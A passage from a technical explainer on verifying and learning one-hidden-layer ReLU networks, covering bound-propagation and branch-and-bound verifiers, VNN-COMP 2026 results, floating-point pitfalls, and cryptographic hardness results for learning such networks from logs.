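Some properties of the same networks are easier to check. A hidden layer is injective if different inputs always produce different lists of hidden outputs, which matters when the input must be recovered from those outputs. Froese and colleagues (2024) prove that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete, but they also give an algorithm whose running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial. After setting the biases to zero, which does not affect the answer, the algorithm looks for a region where the weight lists of the units that are on do not span all d input dimensions. At each stage it finds a set of at most d + 1 units, at least one of which must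 be on in any such region, and tries each in turn. Every unit it switches on adds a new dimension to the span, so the search goes at most d levels deep.

With three inputs, this search has at most 4³ = 64 branches, however many units the layer has. It has an advantage over enumerating regions only when there are many units. With ten inputs, the bound is 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, which is more than the number of regions 50 units can create but far fewer than the roughly 10²³ that 1,000 units can. The advantage also disappears with depth, since the 2026 paper proves that for networks with two hidden layers, detecting a failure of injectivity is W[1]-hard too.

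### Bounding the output without listing regions

Verifiers that people use in practice start by overestimating the network's output, which takes little compute. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the usual definitions, in which a verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. A verifier may also return "unknown", and one that overestimates the output can be sound even if it often returns "unknown".

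Interval bounds are the simplest example. They carry a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, one unit at a time. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. An auditor wants to show that the output never exceeds 1.2. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs between 0 and 1, and the interval bound on the sum is 2. This is correct but useless, because the true maximum is 1. The network computes |x₁ − x₂|, and the two units are never on together. Interval bounds miss this because they treat each unit as if it could reach its highest value independently of the other.

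Splitting the square once, along the line x₁ = x₂, tightens the bound enough to prove the property. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is off and the other is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. The same holds with the roles reversed where x₁ < x₂. Splitting at x₁ = ½ instead would leave a bound of 1.5 on both halves.

Linear bounds do better without any split, because they account for how the units depend on the inputs. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining its values at the two ends. It is at least αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, z runs from −1 to 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the upper lines for the two units gives (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1, an exact bound, because the inputs cancel.

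This method also fails on the networks built from 3-SAT formulas. For the smallest unsatisfiable formula, with three variables and eight clauses, the network's true maximum is 0.5, and the auditor has to show that the output never reaches 1.5. The two units that measure each input's distance from ½ behave like the pair above, so their upper lines add up to the constant ½, and the three distances together contribute 1.5. The clause penalties cannot lower this total at the centre of the cube, where every input is ½, because each penalty unit receives −½ there and so its lower line cannot be above zero. The best linear bound is therefore 1.5, which does not rule out the network reaching the threshold. For every 3-SAT formula with three different variables in each clause, the same calculation gives a best linear bound, before any split, equal to the threshold, whether or not the formula has a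 solution.

### Splitting until the bounds suffice

Branch-and-bound combines these bounds with a search. The verifier first searches for a violating input, usually by repeatedly adjusting an input in the direction that raises the output fastest. If that fails, it computes a bound for the whole box. If the bound is below the threshold, the audit ends. Otherwise the verifier picks a unit that could still be either on or off, divides the box into those two cases, and bounds each separately. It discards every case whose bound is below the threshold and keeps dividing the rest.

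On the eight-clause network, splitting on whether x₁ is below or above ½ fixes the two distance units for x₁ but leaves the bound at 1.5, because every penalty is still zero at points such as (0, ½, ½). Splitting on x₂ as well produces four cases, each with a bound of 1. Since this is below 1.5, checking the four cases is enough for the proof, which would otherwise require checking eight corners or up to 470 regions.

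Each split settles at least one unit, so no case can need more splits than there are units. Once all units in a case are settled, the network is linear there and its maximum can be computed exactly. Branch-and-bound is therefore complete, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. In the worst case, the number of cases is still exponential in the number of units. Its advantage over enumeration depends on how early the bounds let it discard cases, which complexity theory does not guarantee for any particular network.

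Current tools differ mainly in how they compute bounds and what they split. α,β-CROWN, now developed by a team at the University of Illinois, computes linear bounds on graphics processors. Its α part adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bounds, and its β part adds the constraints from each split to the bound computation. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, bounds outputs with zonotopes. It splits the inputs of small networks and the units of larger ones.

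### What the 2026 competition measured

Developers compare these tools at VNN-COMP, an annual competition where organisers run all entries on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The 2026 edition ranked 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). Each benchmark is a set of instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from at most a few hundred parameters to 138 million.

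α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A single benchmark of small networks supplies almost a third of all instances, and without it the winner's share is 91 per cent.

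That benchmark, safeNLP, also provides the best evidence about trained networks with one hidden layer. Its two networks each have 128 hidden units and two outputs, and take as input a sentence that another model has turned into a list of 30 numbers. One recognises people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. For each sentence, the proposers generated misspelled and reworded versions, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Each of the 1,080 instances had a time limit of 20 seconds.

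A network with 128 units and 30 inputs can have up to about 2 × 10²⁹ regions, too many to enumerate. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved every instance. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a violating input and then computes linear bounds without branching. It found all 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 of the 418 properties that hold. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck had to branch to prove the other 257.

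The competition also included worst-case constructions. For the SAT ReLU benchmark, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks with one hidden layer. The networks have 2 to 100 inputs and, like those in the previous section, one hidden unit per clause and two per variable. Verifiers must check the whole unit cube. Four tools solved all 100 instances within the limit of about 100 seconds per instance.

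| Tool | safeNLP: proved, of 418 | safeNLP: counterexamples, of 662 | SAT ReLU: proved, of 50 | SAT ReLU: counterexamples, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 50 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 39 | 50 |
| Bright | 278 | 659 | 50 | 50 |
| NNV | 254 | 645 | 0 | 50 |
| n2v | 161 | 644 | 0 | 50 |
| ACT | 139 | 585 | 1 | 50 |

Even the weaker tools in the table found most of the counterexamples, and the tools differed far more in how many properties they could prove. On the SAT ReLU benchmark, NNV and n2v found a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula but did not prove unsatisfiability for any of the others. This is a practical example of the asymmetry between finding violations and proving safety described in the previous section.

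The perfect scores on SAT ReLU are consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns the worst case. Manino generated the formulas at random to test whether verifiers give correct answers, and did not select them for difficulty. Programs designed for logical formulas routinely solve random 3-SAT instances with 100 variables. The hardest instances may be larger or more carefully constructed than any in the benchmark.

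safeNLP also doesn't show that trained networks are easy to verify in general. A small box helps a verifier because many units stay on, or stay off, throughout it, so the verifier never has to split on them. Most VNN-COMP benchmarks have either small boxes, such as tiny changes to an image, or few inputs. For instance, networks that issue collision warnings to aircraft have five inputs, and a set of control networks that the tools had to check over their whole operating range have two to six. A trained network with 30 inputs might be much harder to verify over every input it could receive than over a box around one sentence.

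Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify without changing what it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen did this for the ReluSplitter benchmark, rewriting networks so that units that used to stay on or off can now switch. If x is between 0 and 1, for instance, the unit ReLU(x) is always on, and an auditor can treat it as linear. The expression ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x) + ½ has the same value on that range, but both of its units switch at x = ½. The two leading tools still solved all 120 instances in the benchmark, which included unmodified originals, while SuperSimple solved 43 per cent. Someone trying to obstruct an audit could apply the same method on a larger scale.

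Verifiers left more cases unsolved on deeper networks. One benchmark consists of 60 instances from image classifiers with several hidden layers. α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve 18 of these instances in 1,000 seconds each. In the competition, it solved 38 of the 60, and no other tool solved more.

### How to read the verdict

A counterexample is easy to confirm, but it refutes only the property the auditor wrote down, which may not be the property that matters. The safeNLP tools found counterexamples in 61 per cent of the boxes, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that might not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

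A timeout is not evidence that a network is safe or unsafe, so how an auditor counts timeouts can change the result considerably. For one of the image classifiers just mentioned, α,β-CROWN proved that 60.3 per cent of test images keep their correct label under small changes, and ran out of time on another 14.3 per cent. The true figure could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent. An unfinished branch-and-bound run still gives the auditor a valid upper bound on the output, which is the highest bound among the cases still open. If the output must stay below 10 and the search stopped with a bound of 10.4, the auditor knows that any violation is at most 0.4.

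"Verified" is the hardest verdict to judge because it can mean different things. For most tools, it means a proof that the property holds for every input in the region. NNV also has a mode for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. SobolBox samples the network, searches for its extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if no output it found violates it. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". On one benchmark of image generators, two of SobolBox's answers were wrong or came without a valid counterexample.

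Tools that aim for proofs can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the 13 tools for a total of 1,135 incorrect answers. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, and its developer attributed the poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, which matters because a false proof is much more dangerous to anyone relying on the audit.

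α,β-CROWN's one penalty came on SoundnessBench, a set of networks in which its own developers had hidden counterexamples that are difficult to find. SuperSimple's search found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Benchmarks like this are necessary because the organisers normally accept a "verified" answer unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of image transformers, ACT answered "verified" for all 200 instances, while the next best tool managed 123. The proposers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Nobody has shown that ACT's answers are wrong, but its score is weak evidence that they are right.

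A verifier could instead output a proof that lists its splits and the bound it reached in each case, so that a much simpler program could check every step. Ladner and colleagues name requiring such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. The list would be exponentially long in the worst case, but it should be manageable for many of the instances that tools now solve in seconds.

Even a correct proof may concern the wrong object. Most verifiers reason about a network as a formula over real numbers, while computers round after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1 but comes out as 0 in standard double-precision arithmetic, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1. The same effect can occur in a network with two hidden units:

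f(x) = −ReLU(x + 2⁵³) + ReLU(2⁵³) + 1.

In exact arithmetic this is 1 − x, so for x between 0.9 and 1 the output is at most 0.1. A computer rounds x + 2⁵³ to 2⁵³. If it then adds the terms from left to right, it outputs 1, and if it adds the last two terms first, it outputs 0. A verifier could therefore correctly prove that the formula stays below 0.2 while the running program outputs 1. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights this large, but someone building a network by hand can choose them.

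Smaller discrepancies occur in ordinary networks, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that they are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs from existing verifiers. VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 partly for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell slightly outside the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both receiving credit. Now the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If that output violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use its counterexample to overrule another tool's proof.

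This makes the competition reproducible but does not show what the same network will do on other hardware. PyRAT accounts for rounding error when it runs on an ordinary processor. It is more thorough to verify the program that will be deployed, including the order in which it adds numbers. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not record enough of these details, so an auditor who wants a guarantee about the deployed system needs its code as well as its weights.

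## Learning the network from examples drawn from any distribution

An auditor who does not have the weights can't run a verifier. Suppose a lender provides only a log of past loan applications and the score its one-hidden-layer network gave each one. Searching the log for violations is easy, but to estimate how the network would score other applicants, the auditor has to learn a predictor from the log. The auditor did not choose the applicants and may know nothing about their distribution, so the learning method should work for any distribution.

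The log usually holds enough information for this. As Servedio explains, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any polynomial-size circuit if running time does not matter. The auditor can also set aside part of the log and test the predictor on it. With 1,000 such examples of a yes-or-no output, the measured error rate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true one. But the auditor may not have a fast way to find a good predictor.

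### Fitting a network of the same form

The most direct approach is to look for weights that give every labelled example its correct label. Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1992) that deciding whether such weights exist is NP-complete even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit, where each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit outputs 1 on one side of a hyperplane, a region called a halfspace. If the output unit computes AND, the network outputs 1 on the intersection of two halfspaces, which is a wedge.

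This is evidence against proper learning only. When a proper learner fails on such a list, no network of the required form fits the list, which settles the NP-complete question. An improper learner may find some other predictor that fits the list whether or not such a network exists, so its success doesn't settle the question. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, consider it unlikely that anyone will derive the hardness of improper learning from standard complexity assumptions without a dramatic breakthrough.

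The problem sometimes becomes easy when the learner may output a hypothesis of a different form from the network. If the output unit computed "exactly one of the two" instead of AND, the sign of a product of two linear formulas would determine the label. That product is quadratic, and linear programming can find a quadratic formula that fits the examples. This method fails for AND because some intersections of two halfspaces over n bits require polynomials whose degree grows in proportion to n. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2024) reports that nobody knows a polynomial-time improper learner for intersections of two halfspaces over arbitrary distributions, and that nobody has real evidence that none exists.

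### From a public key to a training set

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant found a way to prove hardness for every efficient predictor, whatever its form. They used public-key encryption, in which the owner publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt and keeps a private key for decrypting. An eavesdropper who has only the public key can try to read a one-bit message as follows:

1. Flip a coin to choose a bit, and encrypt it with the public key.
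2. Record the ciphertext as an input and the bit as its label. Repeat this to produce as many examples as the learner needs.
3. Run the learner on these examples, and apply the resulting predictor to the intercepted ciphertext.

The labels are the outputs of the decryption function, so a fast learner for any class that contains this function would break the scheme. The argument also rules out weak learning, because a predictor that is right 51 per cent of the time outputs 1 two percentage points more often on encryptions of 1 than on encryptions of 0, and no fast algorithm can do that against a secure scheme. The argument still holds if decryption occasionally fails, as long as errors are so rare that the training set almost certainly contains none.

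An auditor with a log from a network that decrypts knows no more than the eavesdropper, who could have produced the same log alone. But this argument applies to one-hidden-layer networks only if they can decrypt. Kearns and Valiant used schemes based on number theory, such as RSA, whose decryption functions require deeper circuits.

### Decryption in one hidden layer

In *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2009), Klivans and Sherstov found suitable decryption functions in two of Oded Regev's lattice-based encryption schemes. The second scheme is simple enough to show with small numbers, using remainders after division by 17. The private key is a pair of numbers, say (3, 5). To make the public key, the owner picks random pairs, multiplies each by the private key entry by entry, adds the products and shifts the total by a small random error. The pair (1, 2) gives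 3 + 10 = 13, which an error of 1 changes to 14. The pair (2, 6) gives 6 + 30 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 2, and an error of 1 changes this to 3. The owner publishes (1, 2; 14), (2, 6; 3) and more entries of the same kind.

To encrypt a 0, a sender adds up a random selection of entries. Adding the two entries above gives (3, 8; 17), or (3, 8; 0) after taking remainders. To encrypt a 1, the sender also adds 8, about half of 17, to the last number, which gives (3, 8; 8). To decrypt, the owner computes 3·3 + 5·8 = 49, whose remainder is 15, and subtracts 15 from the last number. The first ciphertext gives 0 − 15, which has remainder 2. This is close to 0, so the owner reads it as a 0. The second gives 8 − 15, which has remainder 10. This is close to 8, so the owner reads it as a 1. In the full scheme, the private key has n numbers, and a prime p between n² and 2n² replaces 17. Distinguishing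 the published entries from uniformly random numbers is the Learning with Errors (LWE) problem.

Klivans and Sherstov write the ciphertext in bits. The owner then computes a weighted sum S of those bits, with every weight replaced by its remainder to keep S small. In the miniature, S is −15 for the first ciphertext and −7 for the second. The message is 1 if S lies between −13 and −5, between 4 and 12, or in another of these ranges, which repeat every 17. Otherwise S falls in a gap, such as −21 to −14 or −4 to 3, and the message is 0. S always lies between −52 and 16, which leaves five gaps. The message is 1 exactly when S avoids all five, and a quadratic inequality expresses each of these conditions. For instance, S avoids the gap from −4 to 3 when (S + ½)² > (3½)².

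Expanding the square gives products of pairs of bits. If every example lists these products as extra inputs, the inequality becomes linear and defines a halfspace. A miniature ciphertext has 15 bits and therefore 105 products, so decryption is an intersection of five halfspaces over 120 inputs. The full scheme needs at most n log₂ p halfspaces. Anyone can compute the products from the ciphertext, so listing them reveals nothing beyond the ciphertext itself.

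The theorem applies to intersections of as few as n^ε halfspaces over n inputs, for any constant ε > 0, because adding inputs that are always zero increases n without changing the number of halfspaces. The number of inputs needed is polynomial in the number of halfspaces, but it can be impractically large. With ε = 0.1, a problem that uses 100 halfspaces needs 10²⁰ inputs.

A fast learner for such intersections would solve problems about lattices. A lattice is the grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some linearly independent vectors. Breaking Regev's first scheme would give a polynomial-time algorithm for the unique shortest vector problem. This problem is to find the shortest non-zero vector of an n-dimensional lattice, given that it is shorter than every vector in another direction by a factor of about n^1.5. For n = 100 this factor is about 1,000, ignoring logarithmic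 terms. Breaking the second scheme would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that estimates the length of the shortest non-zero vector in any lattice to within about the same factor. The algorithm would also find n linearly independent lattice vectors within about that factor of the shortest possible set.

The advantage of these lattice problems is that an algorithm that breaks the scheme for random keys would solve them on every lattice, including the hardest. However, they require an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. For approximation factors of √n and above, some of these problems are unlikely to be NP-hard, because that would collapse a hierarchy of complexity classes that most theorists believe is infinite.

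A threshold unit can compute the AND of other threshold units, so Klivans and Sherstov also obtain hardness for networks with one hidden layer of threshold units and a threshold output. A ReLU network whose output layer only adds can't compute the AND that way, but it can decrypt directly, without halfspaces or extra inputs. The expression ReLU(S + 14) − ReLU(S + 13) is 0 when S is −14 or less and 1 when S is −13 or more. Subtracting ReLU(S + 5) − ReLU(S + 4) returns the output to 0 when S is −4 or more. Each switch between 0 and 1 takes two hidden units, and the miniature has eight switches, so 16 hidden units decrypt every message. An auditor with the weights could read off the private key, since the weight on the lowest bit of the first number is −3.

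### Fewer units and different assumptions

Theorists have since asked how few halfspaces or hidden units make learning hard. *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, an earlier version by Klivans and Sherstov (2006), already lowers the number to a fixed power of log n. The argument embeds a small hard problem in a larger space. If the lattice problems take time 2^(n^ε), then learning n halfspaces over n inputs also takes time exponential in a power of n. The same problem with only (log n)^c halfspaces over (log n)^c inputs is still too hard for any algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n, provided c is large enough.

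Amit Daniely and several co-authors replaced lattices with random constraint problems. A random 3-SAT formula with many more clauses than variables almost certainly has no solution, but it may be hard to tell such a formula from one that does. A learner can be used to tell them apart. Each constraint becomes a labelled example, and a solution, if there is one, is the function that produces the labels. The test trains the learner on half of the examples and measures its error on the rest. If the labels are random, no predictor can do better than chance on fresh examples, so doing better is evidence of a hidden function.

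The first assumption of this kind was a broad conjecture about random constraints. In 2014 Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz used it to show hardness for any number of halfspaces that grows with n, however slowly. Servedio recounts that Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer soon refuted the conjecture with an efficient algorithm. In 2016 Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved a weaker result from a more standard assumption, that random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute for large enough K. Their result requires the number of halfspaces to grow faster than log n.

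Daniely and Vardi then recovered the stronger conclusion by assuming instead that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator has a secret string of n bits and a public list of random k-tuples of positions in it. For each tuple, it applies a fixed rule to the k secret bits at those positions and outputs one bit. They assumed that for every exponent s there are a constant k and a rule for which no fast algorithm can reliably tell n^s output bits from coin flips. In the corresponding learning problem, each tuple is an input and its output bit is the label.

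A small network can compute these labels. There are at most 2^k ways to fill k positions with bits, and one hidden unit can check whether the secret has a particular filling at the given positions. Only one filling matches the secret, so the label is the sum of the units for the fillings on which the rule gives 1. A learner that takes more examples may force a larger k, which is why the theorem needs a width that grows with n. Under a stronger assumption about one specific rule, Daniely and Vardi also show that learning an intersection of k halfspaces takes time at least n^(βk), for some constant β. A conjecture by Applebaum and Lovett would allow β = 1/11. At that value the bound for 22 halfspaces is only n², so it is weak for very small networks.

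Tiegel returned to lattices and lowered the number of halfspaces in another way. His examples follow an ordinary Gaussian distribution in every direction except a secret one, along which they lie in thin bands whose labels alternate between plus and minus. Klivans and Sherstov use one quadratic inequality for each gap. An inequality of degree four can exclude two gaps and one of degree six can exclude three, so higher degrees require fewer inequalities. But turning an inequality of degree D into a halfspace takes about n^D inputs. With the best choice of degree, learning is hard once the number of halfspaces grows faster than log log N, where N is the final number of inputs. This assumes that no quantum algorithm solves the lattice problems in time 2^(o(n)), meaning substantially faster than exponential, for approximation factors polynomial in n.

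Tiegel also proves an unconditional lower bound for algorithms that receive only approximate averages over the distribution, not individual examples. To learn k halfspaces, such an algorithm needs either averages accurate to about N^(−ck), for some constant c, or exponentially many averages. The bound applies to gradient descent on the average error but not to methods that use individual examples.

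### Are the inputs contrived?

The examples in the halfspace theorem of Klivans and Sherstov probably don't resemble anyone's log, since most of the inputs are products of other inputs and the examples are ciphertexts made with a particular key. The proof needs this unusual distribution because the decryption functions can compute parity (whether the number of 1s among the bits is odd), and no intersection of polynomially many halfspaces over the original bits can do that.

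Learning can also be much easier when the inputs are more regular. Servedio gives the example of DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) on n bits. The fastest known method for arbitrary distributions takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps. If every bit is an independent fair coin flip, an AND of t conditions is true with probability 2^(−t), so a learner can ignore long ANDs and needs only about n^(log n) steps. A hardness result for strange inputs therefore might not apply to ordinary ones.

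Daniely and Vardi partly answer this objection. They prove that one-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn when the input bits are independent and each is 1 with the same probability, other than one half. When that probability is one half, their proof needs networks with two hidden layers.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues removed the extra layer in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022). Their main theorems concern two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs, but one lemma from the proof is enough to show hardness for one hidden layer and inputs that are fair coin flips. They use Learning with Rounding, a relative of LWE that rounds the result instead of adding a random error. For example, suppose the secret is (3, 5), sums are replaced by their remainders after division by 16, and the results are rounded to multiples of 4. The input (2, 1) gives 6 + 5 = 11,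 which rounds to 12, and the input (1, 2) gives 3 + 10 = 13, which also rounds to 12. The problem is to tell such input-output pairs from pairs with random outputs. The rounded value depends on a single weighted sum, so one hidden layer of ReLU units can compute it in the same way as the decryption function above. The inputs are uniformly random numbers from 0 to 15, whose binary digits are fair coin flips. A learner that beat the best constant guess by a noticeable amount would solve the problem.

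The objection about inputs does not apply to this result, but the result rests on a less secure assumption. Theorists can derive the hardness of Learning with Rounding from that of LWE only if the modulus (16 in the example) is larger than the number of examples. Increasing the modulus does not solve this problem, because a larger modulus requires a larger network, and a learner may use more examples for a larger network. Chen and colleagues therefore assume directly that Learning with Rounding is hard for any polynomial number of examples. Several proposals for encryption that would withstand quantum computers rely on similar assumptions.

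| Result | Size at which learning is hard | Assumed hard | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Sherstov, 2009 | n^ε halfspaces | Lattice problems with factor about n^1.5 | Ciphertext bits and their products |
| Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2016 | Halfspaces growing faster than log n | Refuting random K-SAT | Specially constructed |
| Daniely and Vardi, 2021 | Any growing number of hidden ReLU units | Breaking local pseudorandom generators | Encoded tuples |
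| Daniely and Vardi, 2021 | Polynomially many hidden ReLU units | Breaking local pseudorandom generators | Independent biased bits |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Polynomially many hidden ReLU units | Learning with Rounding | Independent fair bits |
| Tiegel, 2024 | Halfspaces growing faster than log log N | Lattice problems, even in time 2^(o(n)) | Bands along a secret direction |

None of these results uses uniformly random input bits together with an assumption about worst-case lattice problems. Continuous inputs, such as sensor readings or Gaussian data, need a separate argument because they are not bits.

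The weights in these constructions encode a secret, which makes them as artificial as the inputs. In a separate 2020 paper, Daniely and Vardi showed that learning one-hidden-layer networks remains hard when the weights come from certain natural random distributions, again assuming that random K-SAT is hard to refute. Their result allows arbitrary inputs, so the inputs that make learning hard may still be artificial.

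How much the objection matters depends on the lender. If the lender trained its network in the usual way on ordinary applications, these theorems give little reason to expect that learning from the log will fail, and the auditor can check whether it has on the held-out examples. But a lender that has a reason to hide what its network does can choose the weights for that purpose, and an auditor who promises to learn any one-hidden-layer network from its log has to allow for such weights.

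### What else the log records

All these proofs depend on the log containing only inputs and final outputs. If it also contained the output of every hidden unit, the auditor could recover each unit separately. Whenever a unit is on, its output gives a linear equation for its weights and bias, and d + 1 independent equations determine them. An eavesdropper cannot produce such records without the private key, so the cryptographic argument would not apply.

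Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, study a related effect in systems that apply one threshold unit repeatedly to their own output. Learning these systems from final answers alone is hard under cryptographic assumptions, but it is easy if the examples include every intermediate step from a single system. Learning to predict the answers can become hard again if the examples come from two systems that reach the same answers by different steps, with each system handling a different part of the inputs. This can happen even if every example is labeled with the system that produced it.

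## Learning the network from Gaussian examples

Some of the hardness proofs in the previous section use inputs that would not appear in an ordinary log, such as ciphertexts or encoded tuples, and others use strings of independent bits. These proofs leave open whether learning is easier when an auditor's network reads continuous measurements. Theorists study this question with Gaussian inputs, where each of the d numbers is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Such inputs favour no direction and carry no information about the network. Li and colleagues proved that even with Gaussian inputs and only slightly noisy outputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every one-hidden-layer network if a standard lattice problem is hard.

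### The theorem

Each example in the theorem is a Gaussian input x with the label f(x) + ξ, where f is a one-hidden-layer network of width k and ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. σ may be any fixed inverse power of d, such as 1/d or 1/d¹⁰. The width is polynomial in d but must grow faster than √(d log d). A polynomial-time algorithm that learned every such network, even weakly, would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a polynomial approximation factor.

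GapSVP is a yes-or-no version of the shortest vector problem. Given a lattice and a length t, the task is to decide whether the shortest non-zero lattice vector is shorter than t or at least α times t, where α is the approximation factor. Cryptographers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm, classical or quantum, can solve GapSVP for every lattice when α is polynomial in the dimension.

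The theorem covers weak learning, so it rules out predictors of any form, even those only slightly better than a constant guess. The condition on the width is also milder than it looks, because adding inputs that the network ignores, as with the halfspaces in the previous section, makes learning hard even when the width grows like a very small fixed power of d.

### Remainders that look random

The proof uses Continuous Learning with Errors (CLWE), a version of LWE with Gaussian inputs that Bruna, Regev and colleagues introduced in *Continuous LWE* (2020). The secret is a random unit vector w in d dimensions. Each example pairs a Gaussian input x with a number z, computed by multiplying w·x by a frequency γ, adding a small Gaussian error, and keeping only the fractional part. The problem is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which z is uniformly random between 0 and 1 and independent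 of x.

With two inputs, direction w = (0.6, 0.8) and frequency γ = 20, the point x = (0.5, −0.2) gives w·x = 0.14 and γ(w·x) = 2.8. An error of 0.01 changes this to 2.81, so the remainder modulo 1 is 0.81. If the second input rises by 0.03, to −0.17, then γ(w·x) becomes 3.28 and the remainder, without error, is 0.28. A plot of such examples would show stripes perpendicular to w, but examples with 100 inputs can't be plotted this way, and nobody knows a fast way to find w.

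Bruna and colleagues proved that CLWE is hard if certain lattice problems are hard. Their argument uses the dual of a lattice L, which consists of the points whose inner product with every point of L is a whole number. Suppose we are given a target u + v, where u is an unknown dual point and v is a short, unknown offset, and we want to find u. For any point y of L, y·u is a whole number, so the fractional part of y's inner product with the target depends only on y·v. If we draw y from a bell-shaped distribution over L and add a little noise, we get a CLWE example whose secret direction is the direction of v. An algorithm for CLWE can therefore find v, and subtracting v from the target gives u.

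A quantum procedure then uses these solutions to produce shorter points of L, and repeats until the points are short enough to solve the original problem. Each round loses a factor of √d in length, and the proof requires a frequency of at least 2√d to make up for this.

Lower frequencies make the problem easier. Examples whose remainder is close to 0 have inputs in thin parallel layers, and the variance of these inputs along w differs slightly from their variance in other directions. Bruna and colleagues use this difference to detect the layers in time exponential in γ². At γ = 20, the difference is smaller than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so no realistic number of examples would reveal it.

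The quantum step matters to anyone who trusts that lattice problems are hard for classical computers but doubts that they are hard for quantum ones. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, found a direct translation from LWE to CLWE. Combined with earlier work on LWE, it shows that CLWE is hard if GapSVP is hard for classical algorithms, but in lattices of dimension about √d instead of d.

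### From remainders to network outputs

Li and colleagues use a triangle wave φ to turn CLWE examples into the examples that a learner requires. The wave is 0 at every whole number, rises with slope 1 to ¼, falls with slope −1 to −¼, and rises again to 0 at the next whole number. It repeats with period 1, so φ(2.81) = φ(0.81) = −0.19. The auditor can therefore compute φ(γ(w·x) + error) from the remainder, without knowing w or the whole-number part.

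The label should be φ(γ(w·x)), which in this example is φ(2.8) = −0.2, but the value computed from the remainder is off by 0.01. The wave's slope is never steeper than 1, so this leftover error is never larger than the original error, but it may no longer be Gaussian. For instance, if γ(w·x) is 7.25, the wave is at its peak of 0.25, and an error of either +0.01 or −0.01 lowers the result to 0.24. The leftover error therefore depends on the input, and a learner designed for Gaussian noise might fail on it.

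The solution is to add fresh Gaussian noise that is much larger than the leftover error. Let τ be the standard deviation of the CLWE error and σ that of the added noise. Li and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the labels made this way and labels with purely Gaussian noise. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event, so it limits how differently any algorithm can behave on them. Two bell curves with standard deviation σ and centres a distance δ apart have total variation distance at most δ/(2σ). Here δ is at most the size of the CLWE error, which averages τ√(2/π), so the distance for one example is at most

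τ / (√(2π) σ), or about 0.4 τ/σ.

The bound for m examples is m times as large. If the learner uses 10,000 examples, σ is 0.01 and the error τ is 10⁻⁸, the total distance is at most 0.004, so the learner's probability of success changes by at most 0.4 percentage points. The lattice result covers every polynomially small τ, so the proof can choose τ after fixing the learner and the number of examples it needs.

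### Writing the wave as a network

The labels now follow a triangle wave, but the theorem concerns ReLU networks. An approximation to the wave might leave an error too large for the added noise to mask, so Li and colleagues write it exactly on a range from −R to R, where R is a whole number:

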